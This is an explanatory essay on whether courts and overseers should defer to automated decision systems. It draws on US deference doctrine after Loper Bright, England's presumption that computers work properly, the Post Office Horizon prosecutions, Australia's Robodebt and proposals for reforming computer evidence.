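# Whether Delegating a Task to an Automated System Justifies Deference by Courts and Overseers

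## What deference means and why delegation might earn it

Agencies, companies and prosecutors hand many of their tasks to automated systems, meaning software that produces a decision, score, classification or finding using rules written by a programmer or patterns learned from data. When somebody disputes the result, a court or other overseer has to decide how much weight to give it. Other overseers include regulators, auditors and supervising officials who check a decision while it is being made or afterward. Lawyers call it deference when the source of a decision leads an overseer to give it more weight than its stated reasons alone would earn. American courts have shown some version of this respect to human officials since the early nineteenth century, but it is much less clear whether they should extend it to software.

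Suppose a benefits agency pays for home care, and a nurse visits each claimant to set the weekly hours. The agency then replaces the nurses' assessments with a program that calculates the hours from a questionnaire. The program cuts one claimant, Mrs Reed, from 40 hours to 25. She sues, saying that her form wrongly records that she can get out of bed unaided. The agency answers that the program treats like cases alike, which the nurses never did, and that a judge should not recalculate the hours.

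Delegation means handing a task, or the power to decide it, to another person, body or automated system. The figure of 25 resulted from two delegations. The legislature gave the agency the power to set hours, and the agency gave the calculation to a program. Nearly all the existing law of deference developed around delegations from legislatures to agencies.

### Three ways to defer

The judge could start from a rebuttable presumption, which takes a fact as true until the other side produces evidence against it. That shifts the burden of proof, so if nobody produces any evidence, 25 hours stands and Mrs Reed loses. Or the judge could leave the burden where it was and give the program's figure some extra weight, so that it outweighs a doctor's letter of equal merit. Finally, the judge could relax the standard of review, which is how closely a court re-examines a decision. A judge who reviews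 *de novo* works out the right number of hours afresh, while a judge under a lenient standard asks only whether the agency's number was reasonable, and may uphold 25 even when they think 35 was right.

A lenient standard is harder on the claimant than a presumption. A presumption may stop applying as soon as her doctor testifies, but a decision reviewed under a lenient standard can still be upheld, because it can be reasonable even when there is good evidence against it.

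Deference differs from persuasion. McGinnis and Pillari (2026), in *Against Deferential Skidmore*, separate "institutional weight", which a court gives to a view because an agency holds it, from "evidentiary weight", which the view's reasons justify no matter who holds it. A judge who follows a program's calculation line by line and finds it convincing is not deferring. Horwitz, in *Three Facts of Deference*, defines deference more strictly, as putting someone else's judgment in place of one's own. Giving a program's output a little extra weight among the evidence might not qualify under that definition, since the judge still does the weighing. A broader definition that includes this extra weight is more useful for software, where it can decide thousands of small cases.

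### The choice, the design and the output

It also matters whether the judge is deferring to the agency's choice to automate, the design of the program's questions and weights, or the figure the program produced for one woman. A judge can defer to the choice to automate, because running an office efficiently is the agency's business, and still ask whether the design fits the statute. Even if the design is fine, the figure might be wrong because somebody ticked the wrong box about getting out of bed.

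The closest parallel to the benefits program in older case law involves a table of numbers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American nuclear plants, had to consider each plant's environmental effects. It did not want every licensing board to reargue the long-term storage of waste, so it issued a rule with a table of standard values for the boards to use. For one value, the Commission assumed that buried waste would release nothing. A court of appeals struck the rule down, and the Supreme Court reversed in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. NRDC* (1983).

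The Court found the use of a generic table clearly appropriate. It then asked separately whether the zero was arbitrary and capricious, the American test of whether an agency considered the relevant matters and gave reasons that connect the evidence to its decision. It also noted that no individual environmental statement using the table was before it. Each approval therefore left the next, more specific question open. In the same way, a court that respects the decision to automate has not yet decided whether Mrs Reed's 25 hours are justified.

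Lawyers remember *Baltimore Gas* for saying that a reviewing court "must generally be at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions within its special expertise "at the frontiers of science". That line is the last of three considerations in the opinion, though taken alone it seems to favor anyone defending a complicated model. The Court had already stressed that the zero served a limited purpose and that the rest of the table deliberately overstated the harm. It had also found that the Commission had disclosed the risks, including that water might enter a salt repository after a geological fault or a meteor strike. Elliott (2021) calls the idea of being most deferential at the frontiers of science incoherent, and sees no sign in the opinion that the Court meant to replace the standard of review it had applied a few years before. Even on a generous reading, the agency in *Baltimore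 Gas* earned deference by disclosing its uncertainties, which a bare number in a letter does not do.

### Why human delegates receive deference

A court may defer to a body because the legislature gave it the authority to decide, even if the court does not think the body is the better judge. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024), a report for the US Congress, gives two examples. In *Gray v. Powell* (1941), Congress had left an agency to decide whether a railroad that burned coal counted as a coal "producer", and the Supreme Court let the agency's answer stand. In *NLRB v. Hearst Publications* (1944), the Court accepted the labor board's finding that newspaper sellers were employees, partly because Congress had assigned the board that question and partly because the board dealt with employment every day.

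The second reason is expertise, and the classic case is the Supreme Court's *Skidmore v. Swift & Co* (1944). Seven men at a Texas packing plant spent several nights a week in or near the company fire hall. They could sleep or play pool unless an alarm rang, and they claimed overtime for the waiting. The official who enforced the wage law thought that all of this time should count except the hours they spent sleeping and eating. The Court held that his view did not bind judges but deserved respect, because it rested on more specialized experience and broader investigation than a judge is likely to get from one case. How much respect depends on the thoroughness of the official's consideration, the validity of his reasoning and his consistency over time. Lawyers now call this Skidmore weight. The program's letter to Mrs Reed would deserve little of it, because the letter contains no reasoning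 and no sign of consideration, so only consistency could count in its favor.

A third ground for deference is a record of reliability, though the doctrine usually comes no closer to it than consistency. People trust a surveyor whose past surveys turned out right. Courts seldom ask an agency for its error rate, and instead rely on signs such as long experience and consistent opinions. These signs are some evidence that human officials are reliable, since a view that survives changes of staff has probably survived some argument. They are much weaker evidence for software, because a program with fixed rules gives the same answer to the same inputs every time, even when that answer is wrong. To learn whether a program is reliable, someone has to validate it by testing it against known answers under conditions like those in which the agency will use it.

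The last ground for deference is public accountability. Agency heads answer to an elected president, while judges answer to no electorate. In his speech *Chevron on Trial*, Ray, a former head of the White House office that reviews federal regulations, doubts how far this argument goes. He argues that Congress has the better democratic claim and that a president with many goals has reasons a judge lacks to stretch a statute. Fitzhenry and Canaparo, in *Judicial Humility & Reticence in Administrative Law*, ask why the argument should favor agencies at all when Congress is more accountable than they are. In Mrs Reed's case, accountability supports deference to the agency head, whom the public can at least blame. It supports deference to the program only if that official can explain and correct what the program does.

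### What American courts still defer to

For forty years, *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984) combined three of these grounds in one rule. Courts applied a statute as written if it was clear, but if it was ambiguous, they had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency, even if they would have read it differently. The Congressional Research Service identifies three assumptions behind the rule: ambiguity in a statute signals a grant of authority to the agency, agencies know more than courts, and agencies are more accountable.

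The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), after herring fishing businesses challenged a rule that made them pay for observers on their boats. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though an agency's view may inform their judgment.

Much judicial deference to agencies survives *Loper Bright*, because *Chevron*, which it overruled, covered only questions of law. According to the Congressional Research Service, courts still apply arbitrary-and-capricious review where Congress has given an agency discretion over policy. On facts, the Court noted in *Loper Bright* that before 1946 it often treated agency findings as binding if there was evidence to support them. McGinnis and Pillari, who are critical of deference, accept that the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 prescribes deferential review of facts. Legal Planet's *After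 Loper, It's Skidmore All the Way* (2024) highlights a passage in the opinion that falls between law and fact, which says that an agency's reading of a statute may be especially informative where it rests on factual premises within the agency's expertise.

If Mrs Reed's agency is federal, her suit raises questions of fact, policy and law. Whether she can get out of bed is a question of fact, and how to spread a fixed budget over many claimants is a question of policy. But suppose the program also deducts hours whenever an adult relative lives in the house. Whether the statute allows that deduction is a question of law, even if the answer is written down only in a line of code, and after *Loper Bright* the judge should decide it afresh. That question is hard to notice because the program combines factual and legal determinations into a single number. Fitzhenry and Canaparo observe that the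 hardest agency cases are those where a determination could pass as either factual or legal, since the label largely determines how closely the judge will review it.

Courts and scholars disagree about what *Skidmore* weight now amounts to. McGinnis and Pillari report that the federal appeals courts have begun to split. The Ninth Circuit still gives an agency's reading respect for its thoroughness, consistency and relative expertness. The Fifth Circuit reasons that the best reading needs no deference and any other reading deserves none. McGinnis and Pillari want courts to treat agency views only as information, while Jacobi and Mickel (2025), in *Skidmore in the Post-Loper Bright Era of Environmental Law*, hold that *Skidmore* is now central to the review of agency interpretations.

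On technical and factual judgments, the Supreme Court has if anything moved the other way. According to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, the justices ruled 8–0 in May 2025 that an appeals court had given too little deference to a federal board's environmental study of a planned railway. The study did not have to cover separate projects upstream and downstream. According to *SCOTUS Reins in NEPA*, a summary by the law firm Holland & Hart, the Court reasoned that choices about the scope and detail of such a study depend on facts, context and policy, so courts should defer to them within "a broad zone of reasonableness". However, Zeeh (2026) notes in *NEPA Declawed* that the Court kept the definition of the statute's terms for independent review.

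*Seven County* is of doubtful help to an agency that runs a benefits program. ACOEL, a body of environmental lawyers, points out that the opinion ties its deference to the environmental statute being "purely procedural." That statute requires agencies to study environmental harm but does not forbid it. A law that entitles Mrs Reed to care requires a correct result, so she does not get what she is owed if a well-conducted study reaches the wrong one.

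### Four conditions for deferring to expertise

Expertise is the ground for deference that a program might seem to share with a human official. Ray (2023), in *Lover, Mystic, Bureaucrat, Judge*, breaks it into four conditions: the agency must have some technical knowledge, that knowledge must make a better decision possible, the agency must actually have used it, and the court must lack it and be unable reasonably to acquire it. Ray, a critic of deference, was writing about interpretations of statutes and regulations, but the conditions can be applied to findings of fact with little difficulty. He treats them as a good but not conclusive reason to defer.

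**The agency has the expertise.** Ray insists that an agency knows only what its staff know. If the nurses at Mrs Reed's agency devised the questionnaire and its weights, the agency has the expertise. If it bought the program and nobody on the staff can explain how the answers become hours, the vendor's engineers have the expertise instead. If the model learned its weights from data, perhaps nobody has it. Ray's premise rules out the possible reply that the agency has the expertise because it owns the program. Owning a program doesn't give the staff the knowledge in it, just as owning a library doesn't teach them what is in books they haven't read.

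**The expertise improves this decision.** Ray's example is *King v. Burwell* (2015), in which the Supreme Court would not defer to the tax authority on a question of health insurance, despite the authority's expertise in tax. A program may be very good at predicting how many hours of care people with similar answers used in the past, but that doesn't establish how many hours Mrs Reed needs, particularly if people like her have long received too little care.

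**The agency used its expertise.** In *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006), another of Ray's cases, the Court refused deference to a regulation that merely repeated the statute, because the agency had not drawn on its experience to write it. A caseworker who checks the score against Mrs Reed's file has used some expertise, whether she keeps the figure or overrides it, but one who signs whatever the screen shows has used none. Automation bias makes the two hard to tell apart. It is the tendency to follow an automated output, or to miss what it fails to flag, when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. The nurses who helped to write the questionnaire used their expertise on its design, but none of them assessed Mrs Reed.

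**The court lacks it and cannot readily acquire it.** Fitzhenry and Canaparo say that courts regularly enforce the other conditions but pay little attention to this one. Ray argues that judges learn from experts all the time and need only the knowledge that bears on the dispute, as a patient can follow the reasons for a diagnosis without going to medical school. This condition depends on how hard it is for the agency to explain and for the judge to understand. If the program runs on fixed rules, the agency can print the rules, the answers and the arithmetic, and a judge can follow them in an afternoon, so this ground gives no reason to defer.

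The trouble comes with opacity, when a reviewer cannot learn why a system gave an output because of secrecy, lack of skill or the nature of the model. Secrecy is a poor excuse, since an agency that signed a confidential contract created the obstacle itself. Ray sets aside knowledge that nobody can put into words, such as what it is like to see red, arguing that agencies don't have it and could hardly act on it if they did, because staff must persuade colleagues, lawyers and political superiors before a rule goes out. That assumption fails for a learned model, because an agency can act on its output even when no one on staff can explain it. Such an output satisfies the fourth condition, since the judge cannot learn the reason for it, but fails the first, since the staff don't know the reason either. By Ray's test it therefore earns no deference for expertise, however capable the model. Deference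 would need some other ground, most plausibly a record of being right.

Ray's argument that explanation takes little effort has a limit here. His evidence, much of it from his own time in government, concerns major regulations, which many people discuss before they are issued. A benefits office that settles thousands of claims a month holds no such discussions, and fully explaining every figure could cost more than the care in dispute. He allows that courts may sometimes presume expertise instead of requiring proof each time, depending on how often the presumption would be wrong and how serious the errors would be. Applying that test to an automated system requires someone to measure its error rates.

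Five positions compete over what the judge should do with Mrs Reed's 25 hours:

- presume that the program was working properly until she produces evidence that it was not;
- defer to the program because it is more accurate than the people who would otherwise decide;
- withhold deference because the agency automated the task;
- make deference depend on validation, and confine it to the validated domain, meaning the tasks, populations and conditions for which someone has tested the program's accuracy;
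- require a human being to make the decision, however accurate the program is.

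## The legal presumption that a computer was working properly

When a prosecutor relies on a figure that a computer produced, English criminal courts presume that the computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it wasn't. Few legal rules defer to machines so openly. Until 2000, the prosecutor had to show that the computer was working properly.

### From section 69 to the presumption

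Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a statement in a computer-produced document was inadmissible unless the party relying on it could show that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use of the computer had made the statement inaccurate. That party also had to show that the computer had been operating properly at all material times, or that any fault had not affected the document's accuracy. The defendant did not have to prove anything. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a call for evidence on whether to change the current law, sets out the section's wording.

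Section 69 was easier to satisfy than its wording suggests. In *R v Shephard* (1993), a shoplifting case, a store detective checked the till rolls and found no record of the goods the defendant said she had bought. The House of Lords, then the highest court, accepted the detective's evidence that the tills had been working. She was not a computer expert, but the tills were simple and she knew how the system operated, so the court did not require an expert.

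In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises Parliament on law reform, recommended repealing section 69. It thought the section failed to address the main source of error, which was people entering the wrong data into computers that worked properly. It also thought the section was becoming harder to comply with, since the person holding a printout might know nothing about the distant machine that produced it. And it believed that most faults in the computer itself would be obvious to the user.

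That last belief has attracted the most criticism. Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* cites the barrister Paul Marshall, who calls the Commission's reasoning a "colossal" error because it assumed that operators can see most computer errors and cause most of them. Operators can see a crash, but if a bug enters the same payment twice, the figures still look orderly and the operator has no obvious reason to doubt the wrong total.

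Parliament followed the Commission's advice and repealed section 69 through the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999, with effect from 2000. It put nothing in the section's place, so the courts fell back on a judge-made presumption that mechanical devices were working properly. In *Tingle Jacobs v Kennedy* (1964), a dispute over a collision at a crossroads, Lord Denning presumed that the traffic lights had been in working order. After 2000 the courts applied much the same presumption to an accounting network.

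When a prosecutor produces a computer printout, the court presumes that the computer was working properly at the time. The defendant can challenge this presumption without proving a fault. If they produce some evidence that the software may not have been working correctly, the Ministry of Justice explains, the burden shifts back to the prosecutor to prove that it was.

According to PLC Magazine's *Technology In Disputes* (2025), Parliament removed the equivalent rule for civil cases in 1995 and no presumption replaced it. However, *Tingle Jacobs* was a civil case, so a civil judge who wanted to presume that a computer worked could cite it.

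### The case for the presumption

Most devices work most of the time, and criminal trials use evidence from many of them. Baroness Levitt, a justice minister, made this point in a February 2026 debate transcribed in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). She listed text messages, email chains, printouts from the driver licensing agency, doctors' records and criminal records from the police national computer. She said a broad requirement to prove that every system producing such evidence was working could bring the criminal courts to a standstill.

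The courts have little time to spare. Nearly 81,000 cases were awaiting jury trial in England and Wales at the end of June 2026, almost double the figure in 2020, according to The Irish Times' *Britain scraps heavily criticised plans to curb jury trials after backlash* (2026). Victims and defendants often wait years. Court time spent proving that a phone network delivers messages could have gone to another trial.

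Requiring proof that a computer was working properly also lets defendants challenge evidence that is obviously reliable. *DPP v McKeown* (1997), a drink-driving case, reached the House of Lords because the clock in the breath-testing device was wrong, although nobody had shown that this affected the alcohol reading.

The presumption is also rebuttable, so in theory it saves money only where there is no real dispute. Anyone who has reason to doubt the computer can say why, and the prosecutor must then prove that it was working properly. This is a good argument for the presumption if computer errors are rare among the cases that reach court and a defendant affected by one can find evidence of it, but neither condition held in the Post Office prosecutions.

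### The Horizon prosecutions

Subpostmasters are mostly self-employed people who run local post offices. From 1999 the Post Office moved their accounts onto Horizon, a system that Fujitsu supplied. Horizon recorded each sale, bill payment and cash withdrawal and calculated how much money and stock the branch should have left. If the subpostmaster counted less, the difference was a shortfall. The Post Office demanded the money and itself prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting. But a shortfall was evidence of missing money only if Horizon's total was right.

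Records that might have shown a total was wrong, such as the log of known errors kept by Fujitsu's engineers, were not in the branch. Solicitors Journal reports that the public inquiry into the scandal heard that the Post Office knew of bugs a subpostmaster could not have noticed, and did not disclose them to the people it prosecuted. A subpostmaster could tell the court that the computer must be to blame, but the court would reasonably ask for evidence. According to Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill*, anyone without access to the system is unlikely to have the evidence needed to rebut the presumption.

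Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, was convicted by a jury in 2010 of stealing about £74,000, despite a determined defence. Her lawyers asked repeatedly for records about Horizon's faults and called a computer expert, while the Post Office called an engineer from Fujitsu. The judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison while she was pregnant. She lost because her expert had to look for faults without the records that described them. The presumption alone does not explain her conviction, since the prosecution did produce evidence about the system.

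Many other subpostmasters pleaded guilty without going to trial, often to false accounting, in the hope of avoiding a theft charge or prison. A presumption has much of its effect at this stage, when a lawyer tells a client what a court is likely to accept.

Solicitors Journal reports more than 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015, while PLC Magazine reports more than 900 from 1999. The counts probably differ because the lower one covers only the Post Office's own prosecutions, and other prosecutors also relied on Horizon. PLC Magazine also reports only 90 convictions in the previous 11 years, or about eight a year, compared with more than 50 a year afterward. An increase that large should have made somebody ask whether subpostmasters had really become so much less honest, even though better bookkeeping might catch more thieves.

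Courts began to overturn the convictions only after a civil case. In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), a group action by about 550 claimants, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could and did cause shortfalls, that the early version of the system was not remotely robust, and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts without the subpostmaster knowing. Rebutting the presumption meant overcoming a defence on which the Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*.

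In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021) the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. It held that the Post Office's failures to investigate and disclose made these prosecutions an affront to the court's conscience. It also found that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof, by treating a shortfall on the unreliable Horizon system as a certain loss and leaving the accused to show that there had been none. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in May 2024. In the first volume of its final report, published in July 2025, the public inquiry concluded that senior Post Office employees knew, or at least should have known, that the early version of Horizon could make errors. The Post Office still maintained that Horizon's data was accurate.

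### Whether the presumption was to blame

The government has been reluctant to blame the presumption. The Ministry of Justice's press release *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* attributed the miscarriages of justice to deliberate failures to interrogate and disclose evidence. It added that no change to the presumption could stop a party from misleading a court.

The burden of proof determines who loses when the prosecutor does not disclose the error log. Under the presumption, the subpostmaster loses, so the prosecutor gains by withholding it. A prosecutor who had to prove that the system was reliable ought to lose the case by withholding the log. Solicitors Journal reports that the Post Office had argued for the repeal of section 69 in its response to the Law Commission, and that it began its Horizon prosecutions in the year the repeal took effect.

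Bringing section 69 back may not be enough. It was still in force in the 1990s, when some branches used a program called Capture, before Horizon. Lord Beamish, a longtime campaigner for the subpostmasters, told the House of Lords in March 2026 that Capture was also faulty. According to Parallel Parliament's transcript of the debate, he said there were fewer than 30 Capture cases and that the first was on its way to the Court of Appeal, with the Post Office opposing it. If a witness with a general familiarity with the system can satisfy section 69, as in *Shephard*, so can an official who sincerely believes that a faulty program works.

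### Comparing the costs

The case for presuming that a machine worked can be put as a comparison of costs. Let *c* be the cost of proving reliability in one case, *p* the chance that the disputed output is wrong, *u* the chance that the defendant fails to rebut it when it is wrong, and *h* the harm of acting on it. If proof would catch the error, then presuming is the cheaper rule when

*c* > *p* × *u* × *h*

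The figures below are invented, and only their rough sizes matter. If a thorough examination of Horizon had cost £1 million, spread over 700 prosecutions, it would have come to about £1,430 per prosecution.

| | Breath-testing device | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of proof per case (*c*) | £500 | £1,430 |
| Chance that the disputed output is wrong (*p*) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20 |
| Chance that an error goes unrebutted (*u*) | 50% | 95% |
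| Harm of a wrong result (*h*) | £20,000 | £500,000 |
| Expected harm of presuming (*p* × *u* × *h*) | £1 | £23,750 |

For the breath test, proof costs 500 times as much as the harm it would prevent, while for Horizon the harm is more than 16 times the cost of proof. With the other figures unchanged, proof for Horizon would be worth its cost even if only about one disputed shortfall in 330 were false.

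The chance of error is the number people are most likely to get wrong. Somebody who says computers nearly always work is thinking of all the outputs a system produces, but a court sees only the disputed ones. Suppose a system produces 100,000 monthly branch accounts. A bug creates a large shortfall in ten of them, and somebody steals a similar amount in another ten. The system is right 99.99% of the time, but half of the large shortfalls that reach a prosecutor are false. Breath test results are selected in a similar way, because the police prosecute only drivers who fail. But a failed breath test is more likely to be correct than a shortfall in this example, because drunk drivers are much more common than faulty readings and the device checks itself against a sample of known strength as part of the test.

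The comparison doesn't account for the possibility that proof may fail to find the bug. If proof would catch only half of the errors, it would prevent half as much expected harm. The comparison also assigns a value to the harm of a wrongful conviction, which many people will reject. In English criminal law, prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt because convicting an innocent person is considered much worse than acquitting a guilty one. Reflecting that judgment requires a larger *h*, which makes the presumption harder to defend for any system that isn't simple and well tested.

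### Robodebt and the limits of "working properly"

Australia's Robodebt scheme put a similar burden on welfare recipients without relying on a rule of evidence. Between 2015 and 2019, the government compared the earnings recipients had reported with their yearly income in tax records. Payments depended on earnings in each fortnight, but the tax records often gave only a total for a longer period. The program therefore divided the total evenly across the fortnights and treated the average as the person's earnings in each one.

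Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost the job, and claimed benefits for the second half, truthfully reporting no earnings while on benefits. The program divided the A$26,000 by 26 fortnights, attributed A$1,000 to every fortnight, including those in which the person earned nothing, and calculated a debt. To avoid the debt, the recipient had to find payslips or bank statements that could be several years old.

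In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth* (2021), the class action that followed, the Federal Court recorded that the government had asserted at least A$1.76 billion in such debts against about 433,000 people. That is about A$4,000 each, a lot for somebody on benefits but less than many lawyers would charge to dispute it. An error of this size was more likely to go unrebutted than a larger one, and the program repeated it on a huge scale.

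The law had never required welfare recipients to disprove a debt. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several decisions from 2017 that the agency had to prove a debt and that averaged income was not sufficient proof. The government did not appeal these rulings, but it continued the scheme. In November 2019 it conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging had no proper legal basis, and in 2023 a Royal Commission found the scheme neither fair nor legal.

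Horizon had bugs, but Robodebt's averaging program did what its designers wanted. A judge who presumed that the computer was working properly would have been right, but the debts would still have been wrong, because average income is not a reliable measure of what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The English presumption covers, at most, the machine's operation. It does not establish that the data was right or that the output proves what the agency wants it to prove. Similarly, presuming that the benefits program ran correctly in Mrs Reed's case would not establish that she can get out of bed by herself, as the form it used says.

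### Proposals for reform

The best-developed proposal has two stages. Marshall and eight colleagues, mostly lawyers and computer scientists, set it out in *Recommendations for the Probity of Computer Evidence* (2021). First, the party relying on a system discloses records that a well-run system should already have: the log of known errors, the history of software changes, audit reports, and evidence of how staff dealt with faults. If this material is missing or gives grounds for doubt, that party must then prove that the faults did not affect the evidence in question.

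This order deals with the weakness of section 69. A witness's sincere belief in the system is no longer enough, because the defendant can see the list of bugs. The order also keeps costs down, since copying an existing log is much cheaper than proving that a large program is reliable. It still relies on the party with the log being honest about it, though having no log would now count against that party.

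The government's call for evidence ran from January to April 2025 and asked which systems any reform should cover. The Ministry of Justice proposed to separate evidence that software generates from evidence that a device merely captures or records. The first category would include Horizon and fraud-detection software, and the second would include text messages, photographs and phone extraction reports. The ministry also put breathalyser readouts in the second category, which is odd, since a breathalyser calculates its result. A better reason to exclude them from any reform is that breathalysers do one simple thing and are tested regularly.

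PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project based at Northumbria Law School, proposed a scheme closer to that reasoning. The scheme sorts systems into complex probabilistic systems, semi-automated technologies and regulated rule-based devices, with more scrutiny for more complex and less transparent systems. It would also move the burden of proof to the prosecution.

### The Lords debates and the government's position

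In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti moved an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have reinstated section 69. She argued that the presumption in effect reverses the criminal burden of proof in some cases, according to Parallel Parliament's transcript of the debate. The law reform charity JUSTICE supported the amendment in its parliamentary briefing, *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026). Baroness Levitt accepted that the presumption can be an enormous obstacle for defendants. She objected to the amendment's breadth, but could see "a very different case" for convictions that rest solely or mainly on computer evidence. Another minister, Lord Stockwood, spoke that month of work to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion", according to Global Relay's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*.

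Chakrabarti returned in March with a narrower version, which Parallel Parliament prints in full. It would have abolished the presumption and admitted computer evidence under any of three conditions: nobody challenges it, the court thinks nobody reasonably could, or the court is reasonably satisfied that it is reliable. This answers most of the worry about a standstill, because the contents of a text message, for example, are rarely disputed and so would rarely need to be proved.

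The second condition could cause problems, however. In 2005, a judge who had heard only good things about Horizon might well have decided that nobody could reasonably challenge it. Defendants also need to know something about a system before they can challenge it. Baroness Kidron asked the minister how people would make their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence. Her question applies to any version of the reform.

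Lord Arbuthnot, another long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, read out comparisons that Levitt had sent him. France asks for proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires a system to pass formal tests before anyone relies on its output, and in India a statute sets out how to authenticate such evidence. He pointed out that criminal justice in those countries still functioned. That helps his case, but we can't tell from a line or two in a letter how much proof a French court wants for an ordinary email.

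The government did not accept the amendment. After meeting Levitt, Arbuthnot thought she meant to deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run cases, instead of through legislation. He said this would leave the presumption itself in place. In the same debate (also on Parallel Parliament), Lord Keen, for the opposition, complained that the government had had long enough, since its call for evidence had closed almost a year before. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment, saying that much would depend on the details of the rules and of the guidance for prosecutors. UK Parliament now lists the Bill as the Victims and Courts Act 2026.

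The ministers who gave these assurances belonged to Keir Starmer's government. Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister in July 2026, and in October his justice secretary, Alex Norris, dropped the previous government's plan to curb jury trials, The Irish Times reported. Norris may or may not keep the plan for new procedure rules. Such rules could do a lot of good if they made prosecutors disclose error logs early. But if the presumption survives and a defendant finds nothing in those logs, the court will still start by presuming that the computer was working properly.

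### Machine records in American courts

In American federal courts, by contrast, a party that wants to use a record must first authenticate it under the Federal Rules of Evidence by offering enough evidence for a jury to find that the record is what the party claims. One way to do this for machines, under Rule 901(b)(9), is to offer evidence that describes a process or system and shows that it produces an accurate result. Since 2017, Rule 902(13) has let a qualified person supply that evidence in a written certificate, so a witness doesn't have to come to court just to explain how a server keeps its logs. The other side gets notice and a fair chance to challenge the certificate.

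So the party relying on the machine bears the burden, but the burden is light. The judge asks only whether a reasonable jury could find the process accurate, and the jury then decides how much weight to give the record. In practice this is closer to section 69 than to the two-stage proposal, because neither this rule nor section 69 requires the party to hand over its list of known bugs with the certificate. A Fujitsu engineer who believed in Horizon could probably have signed such a certificate in good faith. A proposed Rule 707 would apply a stricter standard to some machine output, the reliability test that American courts use for expert witnesses.

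## The case for deferring to the more accurate decision-maker

English courts presume that a computer was working properly without asking how often its output is right. On a rival view, accuracy matters most, so an overseer should prefer a system's output to their own opinion if the system decides more cases correctly than the people who would otherwise decide them. The system's record is enough to justify this, even if neither the software nor the agency that bought it has any expertise. People already treat instruments this way. A food inspector who thinks a refrigerator feels cold enough will defer to a thermometer that shows otherwise, usually without knowing how it works.

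### Machine learning under existing American law

Coglianese and Lehr (2017), in *Regulating by Robot*, use the analogy of a thermometer to argue that American agencies can let machine-learning models decide cases without much change in the law. One objection is that such an agency gives away power that Congress meant officials to hold. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress can delegate lawmaking power only if it provides an "intelligible principle" to guide the recipient, and courts have accepted a principle as loose as "the public interest". A machine-learning model needs a more precise guide, an objective function, which is the quantity its designers set it to maximize or minimize. But the Supreme Court held in *Whitman v. American Trucking* (2001) that an agency cannot fix a grant of power that lacks an intelligible principle by adding limits of its own, so a precise objective helps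 only if the statute supplies the goal.

Coglianese and Lehr have a more useful precedent in *Prometheus Radio Project v. FCC* (2004). The Federal Communications Commission limited how many radio stations one owner could hold in a market, and relied on a private company, Arbitron, to measure the markets. A court of appeals found no improper delegation, because the Commission still decided what served the public interest. Coglianese and Lehr think a model can fill the same role as Arbitron. The comparison fits a program that estimates one quantity for an official to use, but it fits Mrs Reed's program less well, because the 25 hours it gave her are the decision itself.

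Part of the argument is out of date. In 2017, *Chevron* was still good law, so Coglianese and Lehr thought a court was unlikely to reject an agency's view that its statute allowed automation. Since *Loper Bright*, an agency can no longer count on *Chevron* deference when it argues that a law telling "the Secretary" to act lets the Secretary act through a model.

Accuracy matters most in Coglianese and Lehr's discussion of due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure before the government takes something away. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of error and the likely value of more procedure, and the government's interest, including cost. A program that makes few mistakes reduces the value of a hearing. Coglianese and Lehr looked for the error rates that judges had tolerated. The Supreme Court accepted 3.3% in *Mathews*, and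 a district court later accepted 4.4%. Courts have found rates of 50% or more too high. Between those levels, the cases are inconsistent. One court called a risk of almost 19% "slight", while Justice Brennan, dissenting in another case, treated less than 12% as high.

Coglianese and Lehr conclude that a program with an error rate below 5% would probably pass. They also point out that the older figures are reversal rates, the share of decisions that somebody appealed and got changed. These rates miss people who were wronged but never appealed, whereas a test of a program counts all its mistakes. A program that gets 8% of test cases wrong could therefore be more accurate than an office with a reversal rate of 3%. They suggest that an agency get comparable figures by waiting between the program's decision and the loss of the benefit, so that people can ask for a hearing and the agency can count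 the reversals.

Coglianese and Lehr make an exception that matters to Mrs Reed. They accept that *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) may still rule out automated decisions about state welfare, because it gave welfare recipients the right to appear in person before the official who would end their benefits.

### The claim that automation would be more expert

In *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, Coglianese (2021) argues that a responsible automated state could be more expert and more accountable than the present one. He compares automated systems with real officials, whose record is often poor. He cites a 2011 study of one Social Security office, where some judges granted fewer than 10% of the disability claims they heard and others granted more than 90%. If a judge from each group had similar caseloads, they would disagree on at least 80 claims in every 100. One of them must be wrong each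 time they disagree, so their average error rate would be at least 40%. A program that was wrong less than 40% of the time would therefore be more accurate than the two judges' average.

He also describes the Veterans Administration's use of an algorithm to predict which veterans are at high risk of suicide. One of the agency's psychiatrists said trained experts were "no good" at this task. Coglianese and Lai's *Assessing Automated Administration* likewise starts from the well-documented errors and biases of human administrators.

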